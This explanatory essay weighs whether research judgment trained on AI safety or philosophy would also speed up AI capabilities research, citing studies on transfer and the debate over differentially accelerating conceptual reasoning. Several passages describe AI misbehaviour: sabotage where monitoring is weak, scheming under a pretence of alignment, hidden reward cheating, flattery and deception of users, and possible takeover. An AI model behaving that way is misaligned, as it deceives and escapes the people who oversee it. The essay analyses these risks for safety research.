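# Whether research taste transfers from safety and philosophy to capabilities work

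## What is research taste, and what would count as transfer?

Research taste is the judgment of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. *Research Taste*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers publish, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". The posts that users have filed under that entry range from advice on machine-learning experiments to advice on theory and conceptual work, but using one term for all this work doesn't show that it all requires the same skill.

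Capabilities research aims to make AI systems perform better or cheaper to train. Safety research aims to make them behave as intended and to reduce the harm they may do. Alignment research is the part of safety research concerned with what the systems aim at. Some safety research, like most philosophy, depends on conceptual reasoning, which is argument about questions that have no agreed method and no accessible ground truth (an answer or measurement to check a judgment against). It is an open question whether judgment trained on safety or philosophical problems would also help researchers choose better capabilities experiments.

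AI developers hope to automate safety research, which requires models that can judge ideas whose worth is hard to verify. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) makes this point and tests that ability. Training models to judge such ideas might also make them better at choosing capabilities experiments, which would speed up the work whose risks safety research tries to contain. Researchers disagree about how likely this transfer is and how much to worry about it.

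### Deciding before the results are in

A capabilities researcher often has to decide which change to a training recipe to test first. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research taste in AI models, gives a sample problem of this kind. The researcher must pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and train a small language model on them. The researcher has 40 hours on a single chip, and the score depends on how well the model predicts clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. One could start by filtering out spam, repeating the scarce Zulu pages, or changing how fast the model learns. The first experiment in the example uses no filtering and the default training settings, and it gives each language an equal share of the tokens,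 repeating the Zulu and Basque pages to fill their shares. This run is unlikely to get the best score, but the researcher needs it as a baseline to measure how much any later change helps.

Suppose a safety team fears that a model will behave well under observation and sabotage its work where the monitoring is weak. The team could write scenarios in which the model would benefit from lying, or compare the model's conduct in obvious tests with its conduct in what looks like real use. It could also use one of the AI-written proposals that Baig and colleagues collected. In that test, some attackers receive only the written description of the monitoring system, while others also learn what a model inside the system would notice, such as delays in its responses. The team then measures how much more often the better-informed attackers succeed. Any of these tests will produce a number, but the team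 has to judge before building the test whether that number would be relevant to deception by a real system. Baig and colleagues point out that a poor first direction can waste a lot of time.

Philosophers choose between objections in much the same way. Take the view that the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare. One objection is that enough lives barely worth living would then outweigh any number of excellent ones. Another is that welfare isn't the sort of thing that adds up across people. The first is famous, and defenders of the view have their replies ready. The second is more radical, but it may prove too much, since it also threatens many rival views. A philosopher with a month to work has to guess which objection will be fruitful, and no measurement will settle afterwards whether the guess was good.

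### Two definitions

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test covers only the last two, because it gives the researcher a fixed problem. They measure these in computing time, so someone who matches an expert's score using half as much computing time for experiments has, by their measure, twice the expert's taste.

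*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. A paper's impact is the total number of citations it is expected to receive after publication. Skill at judging is the share of paper pairs, matched by field and date, in which the judge picks the paper with the higher impact. Skill at proposing is the average impact of the ideas someone proposes.

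These definitions can disagree about the same work. An experiment that cleanly settles a dull question shows taste by Jaffe and Sherburn's definition, apart from the choice of problem, but earns few citations. A fashionable idea can earn many citations even if the experiment behind it is badly confounded. Tong and colleagues also leave out the interpretation of results, where much research goes wrong. The worry about capabilities work concerns which experiments people run and what they conclude from them, so the broader definition fits it better. By that definition, research taste is the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and interpret their results well.

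Citations then become one imperfect measure of part of that ability, and expert opinion is another. Baig and colleagues count a model as right when it prefers the safety proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. Using different measures makes results hard to compare. A model could do well on safety proposals and badly on capabilities experiments only because one test measures expert approval and the other measures saved computing time, even if the model's underlying judgment were the same in both.

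Research taste does not include carrying out the experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses AI in its own work, similarly distinguishes engineering (writing the code and overseeing training) from research (deciding what to run and interpreting the results). The two are hard to separate in practice, because a bug in the code makes a good idea look bad. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore have the model under test only describe its experiments, while a separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, writes and runs the code. If a description is so vague that this agent would have to make research decisions itself, it goes back for revision.

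Knowledge is harder to separate from taste, because taste draws on it. Still, a researcher can know a fact and fail to act on it. Current models can easily explain that repeating a training run from a different random start gives a slightly different score. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Facts about web text won't help anyone choose an objection in ethics, but a habit of asking whether a result is just noise might transfer to other fields.

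### How training changes a model

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a narrower set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers written by people or other models. A developer could train safety judgment this way by collecting pairs of research proposals, attaching experienced researchers' choices and reasons, and training the model to reproduce them. The model might learn how researchers weigh a proposal, or it might learn only which topics these particular researchers like. Baig and colleagues saw signs of the shallower kind of learning when they put example judgments in the prompt without fine-tuning, as models often just checked which techniques a given researcher preferred.

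In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers instead of from examples to imitate. It writes several answers, a rule scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Tong and colleagues use this method to train a judge, a model that predicts which of two papers is cited more. For each pair, the model writes a group of answers with their reasoning. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, any other gets 0, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Proposing new ideas has no answer key, so the researchers have the trained judge compare every idea in a group with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Philosophy and much of safety research have no answer key either, so training judgment in them by reinforcement requires a reward based on somebody's opinion or on a model of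 it.

Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has, by prompting or light training, rather than giving it a new one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. It is often unclear whether fine-tuning is bringing out a latent ability or adding an absent one. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) has results against the common view that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model could already do, though they come from one trained model in one domain.

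A higher score on capabilities proposals after training on safety proposals might not mean that research taste transferred. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Training on safety proposals might remove this order bias, and the model might then score higher on any test that offers two options, including tests on capabilities experiments, without having learned anything about research.

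### Transfer and the transfer ratio

Transfer is a change in skill at one kind of task caused by training on another. The transfer ratio puts a number on it, with both gains in the same units:

transfer ratio = gain on the untrained task ÷ gain on the trained task

Suppose a developer trains a model on safety proposals, and its score on a test of safety judgment rises from 55 to 65. Its score on a test of choosing capabilities experiments, for which it had no training, rises from 50 to 54. The ratio of the second gain to the first is 4/10, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the untrained skill improved as much as the trained one, and 0 would mean no transfer. Far transfer is transfer between tasks that share little content or setting. Philosophy is further from capabilities experiments than safety experiments are, because safety and capabilities experiments often involve the same models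 and statistics.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a similar ratio. They divide a model's average gain on other tests by its average gain on mathematics, with each gain expressed as a percentage of the starting score. Their results show that such a ratio can be badly misleading unless the gains are reported with it. One model had an index of 741.5 percent for reasoning outside mathematics, but its average mathematics score had risen only from 27.7 to 32.3, so the divisor was small. Most of the gain elsewhere came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, and the model got worse on two of the other three tests. Another model showed much better transfer with an index of only 79.6 percent, since it made a large gain in mathematics and improved on all four of the other reasoning tests.

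The ratio can also fall below zero. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) describes negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another, often worse than it was before any fine-tuning. Transfer can also differ by direction. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), fine-tuning on code raised a model's mathematics score by 9.4 points, while fine-tuning on mathematics lowered its code score by 1.05.

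Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, found similar asymmetries under tighter control. They generated eight types of task from one collection of neuroscience papers and always trained on 6,000 examples in total. Practice at criticising research methods did the most damage to accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. On a model with 32 billion parameters, training on all the other task types in equal parts raised that accuracy only from 20 to 22 percent. Dropping the critiques and two more task types brought it to 34 percent. Part of that difference must come from the critiques displacing other examples, since the total was fixed. Writing critiques of papers on motor control is also very different from choosing an experiment. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that a model which learns to find flaws in research will get better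 at every other kind of thinking about research.

### Correlation, causation and size

People who say that taste "transfers" may mean that good judges in one field tend to be good judges in another. This is a claim about a correlation among existing people or models. If the models that rank safety proposals best also choose the best capabilities experiments, general ability could explain the whole correlation, because stronger models do better at most things. Jaffe and Sherburn allow for a similar explanation of their own results, in which experimental taste may have improved as a by-product of general progress, without any developer training for it directly.

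The claim that training in one field improves judgment in the other is causal, so testing it takes an experiment. Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 existing models and found that those trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than those trained by imitation. But the models also differed in size, design and training data, any of which might have mattered. So the researchers trained copies of a single model by each method on the same mathematics problems. They found the same pattern, which supports a causal claim about the training method because the copies shared the same starting model and problems.

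The invented 4-point gain needs a similar check. Suppose the developer fine-tunes another copy of the model, for just as long, on unrelated two-option questions. If this copy gains 3 points on choosing experiments and nothing on safety judgment, only 1 point can be attributed to the safety training, and the ratio drops from 0.4 to 0.1. A lack of correlation doesn't rule out transfer, either. Existing models might show no link between philosophical and experimental judgment because their developers never trained them much on philosophy, and such training could still affect experimental judgment.

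The size of the transfer also matters. Ratios of 0.4 and 0.02 both count as transfer, but only 0.4 looks like a reason to change a training plan. Even 0.4 is hard to interpret by itself, since four points on a test of experiment choice might save a laboratory a great deal of computing or almost none. The effect also depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. A developer who wants a model to choose better capabilities experiments can train it on those experiments directly, often getting a score within hours, so transfer from safety or philosophy speeds up capabilities work only by what it adds to direct training.

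## Who expects the judgment to transfer, and what follows if it does?

People who want to train AI models in philosophy and other conceptual reasoning mostly want them for safety work. Their aim is differential acceleration, which means speeding up the abilities that help safety relative to dangerous ones. Suppose AI that can automate safety research would arrive a year before AI that can seize power. Training that brings the automated safety researcher forward by six months widens the gap to eighteen months. But if the same training also makes models better at choosing capabilities experiments, the dangerous AI arrives sooner too, and the gap may be no wider than before.

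### The case for improving conceptual reasoning early

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny (2026) expect that people may have to hand over nearly all safety work to AI systems, including decisions about strategy. They would rather do so with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to hide bad intentions. Whether a weaker system can do the job depends on its capability profile, the mix of things it does well and badly. It has to be able to automate AI research, as well as handle messy conceptual problems, foresee safety issues and make sound decisions where feedback is poor or never comes.

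Companies already have strong reasons to automate AI research. If philosophical skill and good judgment lag behind, a developer has to wait until models are so capable overall that even their weaker skills are good enough. By then, the models may also be much better at reasoning that humans can't read, which makes undetected misalignment more likely, and there is less time before other dangers arrive. Greenblatt and Stastny also mention that AI could take over before it can do all of the safety work, though they consider this unlikely.

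They admit that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. They prefer to improve models narrowly, for example in philosophical skill and wisdom, because making models more useful across the board would clearly speed up AI progress if it succeeded. They would consider that broader effort only late in the process, if nothing else removed the bottleneck. So the plan works best if a developer can improve a model's philosophy without improving much else.

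Their training methods, however, rely on transfer. Philosophy is hard to score, so they suggest training on easier-to-score tasks that draw on similar skills, such as forecasting, decisions in games under heavy uncertainty, and some kinds of research taste. They also suggest testing many kinds of training and scaling up those that happen to improve conceptual ability. They think models powerful enough for a handover would very likely show substantial transfer between different kinds of training.

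Even if research taste transfers to philosophy, judgment in philosophy may not transfer to research. But the research taste that is easiest to score is probably taste in machine-learning experiments. A developer who trains a model on those experiments directly improves it at capabilities research, whether or not anything transfers from philosophy.

The value of this also depends on what companies would do anyway. Greenblatt and Stastny see little short-term commercial reason to give models good judgment in fields with very poor feedback. A company may find it easier to train models heavily on tasks it can check and rely on the skills to transfer. That could produce models specialised in AI research and a few profitable niches, which become good at safety work only once they are extremely capable. Greenblatt and Stastny also acknowledge that commercial work on hard-to-check tasks might produce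 methods that solve much of the problem, but they have no firm view on how likely this is.

A team at Redwood is already working on the conceptual part. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) present a combined score from three tests of such reasoning in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They argue that once models reach expert level at it, AI might produce far more work on reducing AI risk than unassisted humans do. Whether people address the risks in time may then depend on how early models reach that level relative to when they gain high-risk capabilities. The team therefore wants to selectively improve reasoning about how to align and govern AI, and about how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems.

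Caspar Oesterheld acknowledges that his team's work overlaps with capabilities work. In MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to a training programme in AI safety research, he writes that many of the relevant skills, such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, also cause AI risk. His team looks for abilities that companies' default training will neglect or damage, for instance by rewarding models for flattery.

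Focusing on abilities that the companies neglect is a sensible way to avoid duplicating their work, but those abilities may still be useful to them. A company may neglect conceptual reasoning because nobody has a good way to score it, and a team that finds one removes that reason.

Members of a project now housed at Redwood gave a more direct reason on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects. They wrote that they believe conceptual research is more useful for many safety applications than for capabilities research. This claim is about how much each field needs conceptual reasoning, which is separate from how well a model's training in one field transfers to another. If capabilities research needs very little philosophy, a model could get much better at philosophy and barely improve at choosing experiments. But a small improvement in a general skill, such as noticing that a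 conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, could help a great deal in both fields.

Redwood's *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* announces a longer post on why the research is differentially beneficial and refers readers in the meantime to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Forethought. Cooper likewise announced posts "properly arguing the case". A longer defence of the agenda, *A basic case for differentially accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities*, had appeared on LessWrong by late November 2026, and williawa (2026) replied at length in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*. According to williawa, the defence treats faster AI progress as a smaller downside than the risk that better conceptual reasoning might encourage scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals.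 The defenders expect conceptual reasoning to accelerate safety more than it accelerates scheming.

### Would the ability arrive anyway?

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy eventually, without special effort. By "human-like" philosophy he means the kind that people would endorse on reflection. His main worry is whether a system that can reason this way will do so. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

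One of his examples is manipulation. Suppose a very capable AI has to present a choice to a person and can predict that one wording will produce a yes and another a no. Asking the person which wording is fair may not help, because the wording of that question could also determine the answer. The AI has to extend the ordinary concept of manipulation to a case that people have never faced. It might correctly predict how thoughtful people would extend the concept and still extend it differently.

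Carlsmith adds that timing may matter even if the ability arrives by default, because people will want earlier systems to help with safety work. If he is right, most of the benefit of training philosophical ability comes from getting it sooner. The possible harm also comes from getting it sooner, so both are greater if the ability would otherwise take a long time to arrive.

His account of philosophy gives reasons both to expect transfer and to doubt it. He suggests that much of philosophy may be an extension of clear conceptual reasoning, together with logic, consistency with the evidence and a preference for simple theories. He recommends training models in related skills such as mathematics and forecasting, partly because philosophy draws on them. Capabilities research draws on these skills too. But he also thinks that some philosophy, especially ethics, may depend on habits particular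 to humans, so that teaching it would be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics. Learning how people extend the concept of honesty to strange cases would probably not teach a model much about which training run to try next.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog is less sure that philosophical ability comes by default. Evolution didn't select people for solving philosophical puzzles, yet the general reasoning it produced has allowed them to make some philosophical progress. Superintelligence might bring philosophical ability in the same way. But better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent with each other, in which case a system with bad starting points would stay wrong. Bentham's Bulldog finds both outcomes plausible.

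The post also describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman that depends on transfer. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to form beliefs by different rules, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would then ask whichever system did best in mathematics, forecasting and the physical sciences about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this may fail, because success in science may depend mostly on choosing simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may require the right intuitions to begin with. Failure for that reason would also cast doubt on whether training in ethics improves the choice of experiments.

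People disagree partly because they use "philosophical competence" for two different abilities. Weak philosophical competence is skill at complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can test yet, where a clear way of thinking about the problem improves one's predictions. Strong philosophical competence is skill at all philosophical questions, including ones in metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true) that may have no empirical answer.

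Some people argue that developers will build weak competence whatever safety researchers do, because it is useful for many practical tasks and developers can select for it. They can give a model questions whose answers they know but the model doesn't, and see which training methods produce the best guesses. On this view, weak competence is also what a system needs to help build safe successors, because whether a new AI would do something that informed people regard as terrible is ultimately an empirical question.

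Choosing a capabilities experiment fits the definition of weak competence well. The answer is empirical, the researcher can't test every option, and a good framework improves the guess. So I expect weak competence to transfer to capabilities research more than strong competence does, and developers have more reason to build it without help. Safety researchers would therefore make less difference, good or bad, by training weak competence early than by training strong competence.

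But the definition is so broad that it includes high-energy physics, and a system could be superb at physics and still fail badly at predicting what people would find terrible. Success in several such fields, without training in any of them, would be better evidence of a general ability.

### Strategy as an alternative to philosophy

Wei Dai used to hope that AI could be made better at philosophy, so that aligned systems could help people through the transition to more powerful ones. Dai now thinks this may be too hard, and *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* proposes improving AI's strategic competence instead. A strategically competent AI might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, is too dangerous while neither it nor anyone else is good enough at alignment or philosophy. It could then persuade people to pause and help them arrange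 the pause.

Strategy resembles philosophy in that feedback from reality is sparse and training depends on human evaluation. Dai thinks strategy may still be much easier to improve, partly because the target is clearer and partly because high-level strategy is continuous with lower-level strategy that developers already know how to train. That continuity also makes it harder to keep improvements in strategy from helping capabilities work, since a research leader deciding which of ten projects gets the computing budget is making a strategic decision.

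Dai warns that if near-human-level systems aren't aligned, being better at strategy would help them take over. Dai hopes to reach people who are fairly confident that these systems will be aligned but worry about what comes after them, and the proposal makes much less sense for anyone who lacks that confidence. One commenter on the proposal expects strategic competence to track general capability closely, and another expects it to improve regardless because it resembles what developers are already working towards. If they are right, a separate effort to improve it would add little.

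### The case against

WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, a short 2026 note by someone who wants to improve reasoning, mentions strong pushback over dual use and criticizes supporters for not explaining why their work would be differentially good for safety. The pushback starts from the weaknesses of current models, which are bad at messy conceptual reasoning, unreliable on tasks without ground truth, and poor at judging how much to believe. These weaknesses hold back both alignment and capabilities research. For example, an agent that reads too much into one lucky training run is bad at both, for much the same reason.

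Critics doubt that anyone can improve skill at philosophy alone. Being good at philosophy may require being good at messy conceptual thinking in general, and training that produces the narrow skill may work by bringing out the general one. The critics cite models that trained on logic puzzles and then improved on unrelated mathematics tests, and the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a modest trick but helped inspire new training methods. They concede that alignment seems to need more philosophical breakthroughs than capabilities research does, and that skill at philosophy itself would probably be quite useful for alignment and is less likely to help automate AI research.

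Logic puzzles and mathematics are closer to each other than ethics is to machine learning, and both have answer keys. So these examples show that narrow-looking training can transfer, but they provide little evidence about how far training in philosophy would transfer.

Critics also worry that others could reuse the methods. Suppose a safety team works out how to train a model on a few hundred expert ratings of philosophical objections, and the model becomes a much better judge of objections but no better at anything else. A company could then apply the same method to its own researchers' ratings of experiment proposals. Even though the transfer ratio from philosophy to experiments would be zero, the safety team would have sped up capabilities research. Critics add that even a vague description of a technique may let others reproduce it.

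I think this is the hardest of their points for supporters to answer by measuring transfer, because no test of the trained model would detect the problem. How serious it is depends on whether the method is new. Tong and colleagues have already trained a judge of papers on citation counts, and fine-tuning on expert ratings is an obvious step, so a safety team that does the same for philosophy may not be teaching companies much. A method that made such training work with far fewer ratings would teach them more.

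Supporters sometimes reply that a small team is unlikely to help laboratories that already spend billions on improving their models. Critics find this hard to reconcile with supporters' claim that conceptual reasoning is quite easy to improve because the laboratories are ignoring it. If conceptual reasoning also matters for capabilities research, then the laboratories have missed an easy way to improve that research, and a small team might help them despite their spending.

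A supporter has to give up one of these claims, though weakening one may be enough. The overlap could be real but small, so that a large gain in philosophy brings only a trivial gain in research. The laboratories might also have missed the method because its benefits to them are too small to notice. Both answers depend on the transfer being small, so a supporter who relies on either needs some evidence of its size. Critics also note that open-weight models may be easier to improve than the laboratories' best models, and that improving them can be dangerous too.

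Even a favourable balance between safety and capabilities might not settle the matter, because some safety work takes time that AI can't easily shorten. Examples include campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new research programme and developing ways to verify how others use their computing power. Some research problems also have steps that people must finish in order, so adding more workers doesn't help much. Faster AI progress leaves less time for all of this, even if it makes other safety research more productive. Dai hopes that AI would help arrange a pause. Critics answer that AI companies will have the most computing power and the best models, perhaps including unreleased ones, and so will be better placed to argue for what they want.

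Critics also doubt that a lack of conceptual ability is the obstacle to a handover. People would have to trust the AI as well, and current models still flatter users, deceive them and behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Ability seems more likely than trustworthiness to come from scaling or from laboratories' efforts to train research taste. On this view, direct work on alignment helps a handover at least as much as training conceptual ability, with less risk of speeding up capabilities.

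The more confident one is that laboratories will soon develop the ability anyway, the less harm one should expect from a safety team developing it slightly earlier. Critics can reply that even a few months of unnecessary acceleration is harmful, which seems right, but then safety work that was waiting for the ability should also benefit from having it a few months sooner. The size of that benefit depends mainly on whether people would trust the systems enough to use them in that time.

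The critics call differential acceleration an unnecessary risk when other work looks equally promising, such as making models less aware that they are being tested. They don't claim to know that differential acceleration does net harm, but they would like people who pursue it to invite criticism and to decide in advance how they will handle dangerous findings.

They say they would update their view if they saw examples of someone accelerating a narrow ability in a language model without any more general mechanism that would work in other fields. Results in which fine-tuning on one task left others unchanged or worse only partly meet this standard. They show that a gain can stay narrow inside the model, but fine-tuning itself works in almost any field. If "mechanism" includes the training method, hardly any training result could pass, so it would help to ask separately whether the skill spreads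 within the model and whether the method gives other developers anything new.

### The risk of scheming

williawa objects for a different reason. On this account, the AI systems that people worry about are already somewhat misaligned, and weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops the misalignment from turning into scheming. Imagine a model that has come to value high scores for their own sake. It may behave well simply because it never works out what that goal implies for situations in which nobody is watching. A better philosopher might work it out. It might also begin to doubt, on moral grounds, that it ought to serve people at all, and training it to suppress such doubts could damage its philosophy.

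This objection doesn't require any transfer to capabilities research. williawa describes the weakness in conceptual reasoning as almost independent of overall capabilities and of the abilities a system would need to take over. Capable systems could therefore, in principle, stay bad at conceptual reasoning and still do a great deal of narrower safety work.

The two main objections therefore support each other less than they seem to. If conceptual reasoning is closely tied to research ability, companies will raise it as they improve their models, so nobody can count on it staying low. If the two are nearly independent, the argument from shared bottlenecks is much weaker. It is reasonable to worry about both possibilities while unsure which is true, but it would be a mistake to add their worst cases together.

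Greenblatt and Stastny, by contrast, are especially concerned about general-purpose reasoning that people can't see. They want better philosophy partly so that people can hand over work before that kind of reasoning becomes too strong. I don't see how to decide between these views by argument alone. WX Blog proposes measuring whether improvements in particular qualities, such as giving consistent probabilities, come with a greater ability or tendency to deceive. That would take a controlled training experiment, since more capable models may simply be better at both.

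### The factual claims in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that experiments or experience could settle, at least in part:

- Capabilities research depends heavily on the kind of conceptual reasoning that philosophy and alignment require. Critics believe this of messy reasoning in general and are less sure about philosophy, while the Redwood team thinks safety work gains more from it.
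- Training in philosophy or safety judgment produces a general skill that improves the choice of capabilities experiments. Critics think this likely, and williawa's picture of a nearly independent ability suggests a smaller effect.
- Methods for improving conceptual reasoning would give companies something they don't already have and couldn't soon find.
- Companies will develop the ability by default, early enough for safety work. Carlsmith expects it eventually, and Greenblatt and Stastny fear that it may come too late.
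- Better conceptual reasoning makes a partly misaligned model more likely to scheme, by more than it helps people prevent scheming.
- Lack of trust, rather than lack of conceptual ability, is what will hold up a handover of safety research to AI.

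## How much of the judgment is the same in philosophy, safety and capabilities work?

Both sides of the dispute over training conceptual reasoning make assumptions about how closely capabilities research resembles philosophy. One can examine part of these assumptions without data on training by comparing the decisions researchers make in each field and what good decisions require.

### How people check each kind of work

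In an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. He calls the easiest kind to evaluate "number go up", because people only check whether a crisp metric improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, which for him includes biology, physics and mathematics, people ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was useful or whether a hypothesis fits the data. Experiments or proofs still constrain the answers, and experts often end up agreeing. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs help much when people have to judge the work, so they can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

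Typical decisions from the three fields fit into his scheme like this:

| Way of checking | Capabilities research | Safety research | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp metric | Which mix of training data gives the lowest prediction error? | Which training change most reduces a model's flattery of users? | Almost nothing |
| Normal science | Why does a change that helps small models stop helping large ones? | Does penalising a model for writing down bad intentions stop it cheating, or only hide the cheating? | Are these moral principles consistent with one another? |
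| Conceptual research | Which line of research should get most of the computing budget for three years? | How could a safety plan fail with systems that nobody has built yet? | Does this objection refute the theory, or only show that it has a surprising consequence? |

The question about cheating comes from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, one of Carlsmith's examples of alignment research that looks like normal science. They found that the penalty hid the cheating without removing it.

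Capabilities research has more crisp metrics than the other fields, but researchers can't make every decision with them. Carlsmith says he isn't a capabilities researcher, but his impression is that the work, like other sciences, requires research taste, interpreting data and choosing between experiments. His definition of conceptual research also covers some capabilities decisions. It includes futurism because, although the answers will eventually be known, nobody has them when the work needs judging. A laboratory that has to fund one of two architectures now, but can't compare them fairly for three years, is in the same position.

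Safety research has more decisions of this kind. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. They warn that AI agents could therefore produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without meaning to deceive anyone.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research by the methods for evaluating it, whatever skills it takes to produce. Einstein's work on relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Two decisions in different rows of the table may therefore call on the same skill, so the table doesn't rule out philosophy helping with those in the top row. Writing down what makes an experiment worth running helps show what decisions in different rows have in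 common.

### What an experiment is worth

An experiment is useful when it leads someone to a better decision. Its value is:

value of the experiment = expected payoff of the best action after seeing the result − expected payoff of the best action without it − cost of the experiment

*ProbeAudit* (2026), a paper on how AI systems select experiments, traces this approach of maximising expected utility to Lindley's 1956 work. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) recommends rules based on the value of information for expensive laboratory work in particular.

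Suppose an idea for a new training method has a 10 percent chance of working. Adopting it gains 100 if it works and loses 20 if it fails, and running a perfect test loses 2. Without the test, adopting the idea has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, so the laboratory does better to leave it alone, which gives 0. With the test, the laboratory adopts the idea only if it works, which has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10 before subtracting the 2 for the test. The test is therefore worth 10 − 0 − 2 = 8.

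Now suppose a judge does the same calculation correctly but wrongly puts the chance at 1 percent. The test then appears to be worth 0.01 × 100 − 2 = −1, so the judge skips it and the laboratory misses an expected gain of 8.

The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, though. With these payoffs, the test is worth running if the true chance is between 2 and 90 percent. Below 2 percent, the idea is too unlikely to work to be worth testing, and above 90 percent, the laboratory does better to adopt it untested. Judges who said 10 percent and 40 percent would therefore both run the test. If the test cost 9 instead of 2, the range would shrink to 9 to 55 percent, and a judge who said 8 percent would skip a test worth running. So good initial estimates matter more as experiments get more expensive. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing than capabilities experiments,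 so rougher guesses are often good enough for safety researchers.

A judge can also be wrong about the test. Suppose it passes every idea that works but also half of those that fail, perhaps because the laboratory ran it only once and the scores are noisy. Adopting every idea that passes then yields 0.1 × 100 − 0.45 × 20 = 1, and after the cost the test is worth −1. Someone who noticed the flaw could skip the test and save its cost or, better, repair it, which would bring its value back to 8 if the repair were free. Noticing the flaw takes some knowledge of statistics but no view on whether the training method is promising.

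Real decisions are more complicated than this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) counts the time an experiment takes, the other uses of the equipment and the chance of failure as costs. It also notes that practical systems have to approximate the calculation, for example by looking only a few steps ahead. Such approximations can still work well. In 2004, the original Robot Scientist, an automated laboratory system, selected experiments about as well as people did, and it was much more efficient than choosing at random or always running the cheapest experiment.

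The formula only compares experiments that somebody has already thought of. The selection method in *ProbeAudit* has the same limit, since it starts from a list of candidate explanations and experiments. Coming up with a good list is a large part of research taste and probably depends on both reasoning and knowledge of the field.

### General reasoning and local knowledge

The reasoning in the example applies in any field, but the prior, which is the judge's estimate before the test, depends on knowing the particular field. A philosopher who had never trained a model could do the arithmetic and might ask whether a single noisy run proves anything, but would have little idea whether to start from 10 percent or 1 percent.

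Several parts of good judgment look as though philosophy, safety and capabilities research could share them:

- Seeing that a measurement doesn't measure what people claim. A safety researcher may realise that a test of honesty only measures whether the model recognises tests. A capabilities researcher may realise that a new data mix scored well because it contained the test questions.
- Asking what would change one's mind. If a laboratory will adopt a method whatever the experiment shows, the experiment is a waste of money.
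- Noticing confusion. An improvement that nobody can explain may come from a bug, and an argument that proves too much may have a false premise somewhere.
- Weighing cost. A month on one objection is a month away from the others, and the same goes for chips.

Other parts depend on the field, and a capabilities researcher can't get them from philosophy:

- Which training tricks survive scaling. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one.
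- Hardware limits. A method that needs less arithmetic can still run slower if it has to move more data in and out of memory.
- What people have already tried, including failed attempts that nobody published.

The shared list may well be incomplete, because nobody has a good account of what philosophical skill consists of. Since philosophy has no agreed method, philosophers may mainly get practice at working without one. Capabilities researchers need that skill when they choose a research programme, but much less when they tune a learning rate.

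In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much local knowledge matters for one part of the job, predicting which changes will help. They gathered 2,653 records of real experiments from nine set-ups for training or running AI models. A language model read a description of a set-up and a proposed change, and predicted how much the change would improve performance. The researchers then scored how well its ranking of the changes matched the measured ranking, where a perfect match scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

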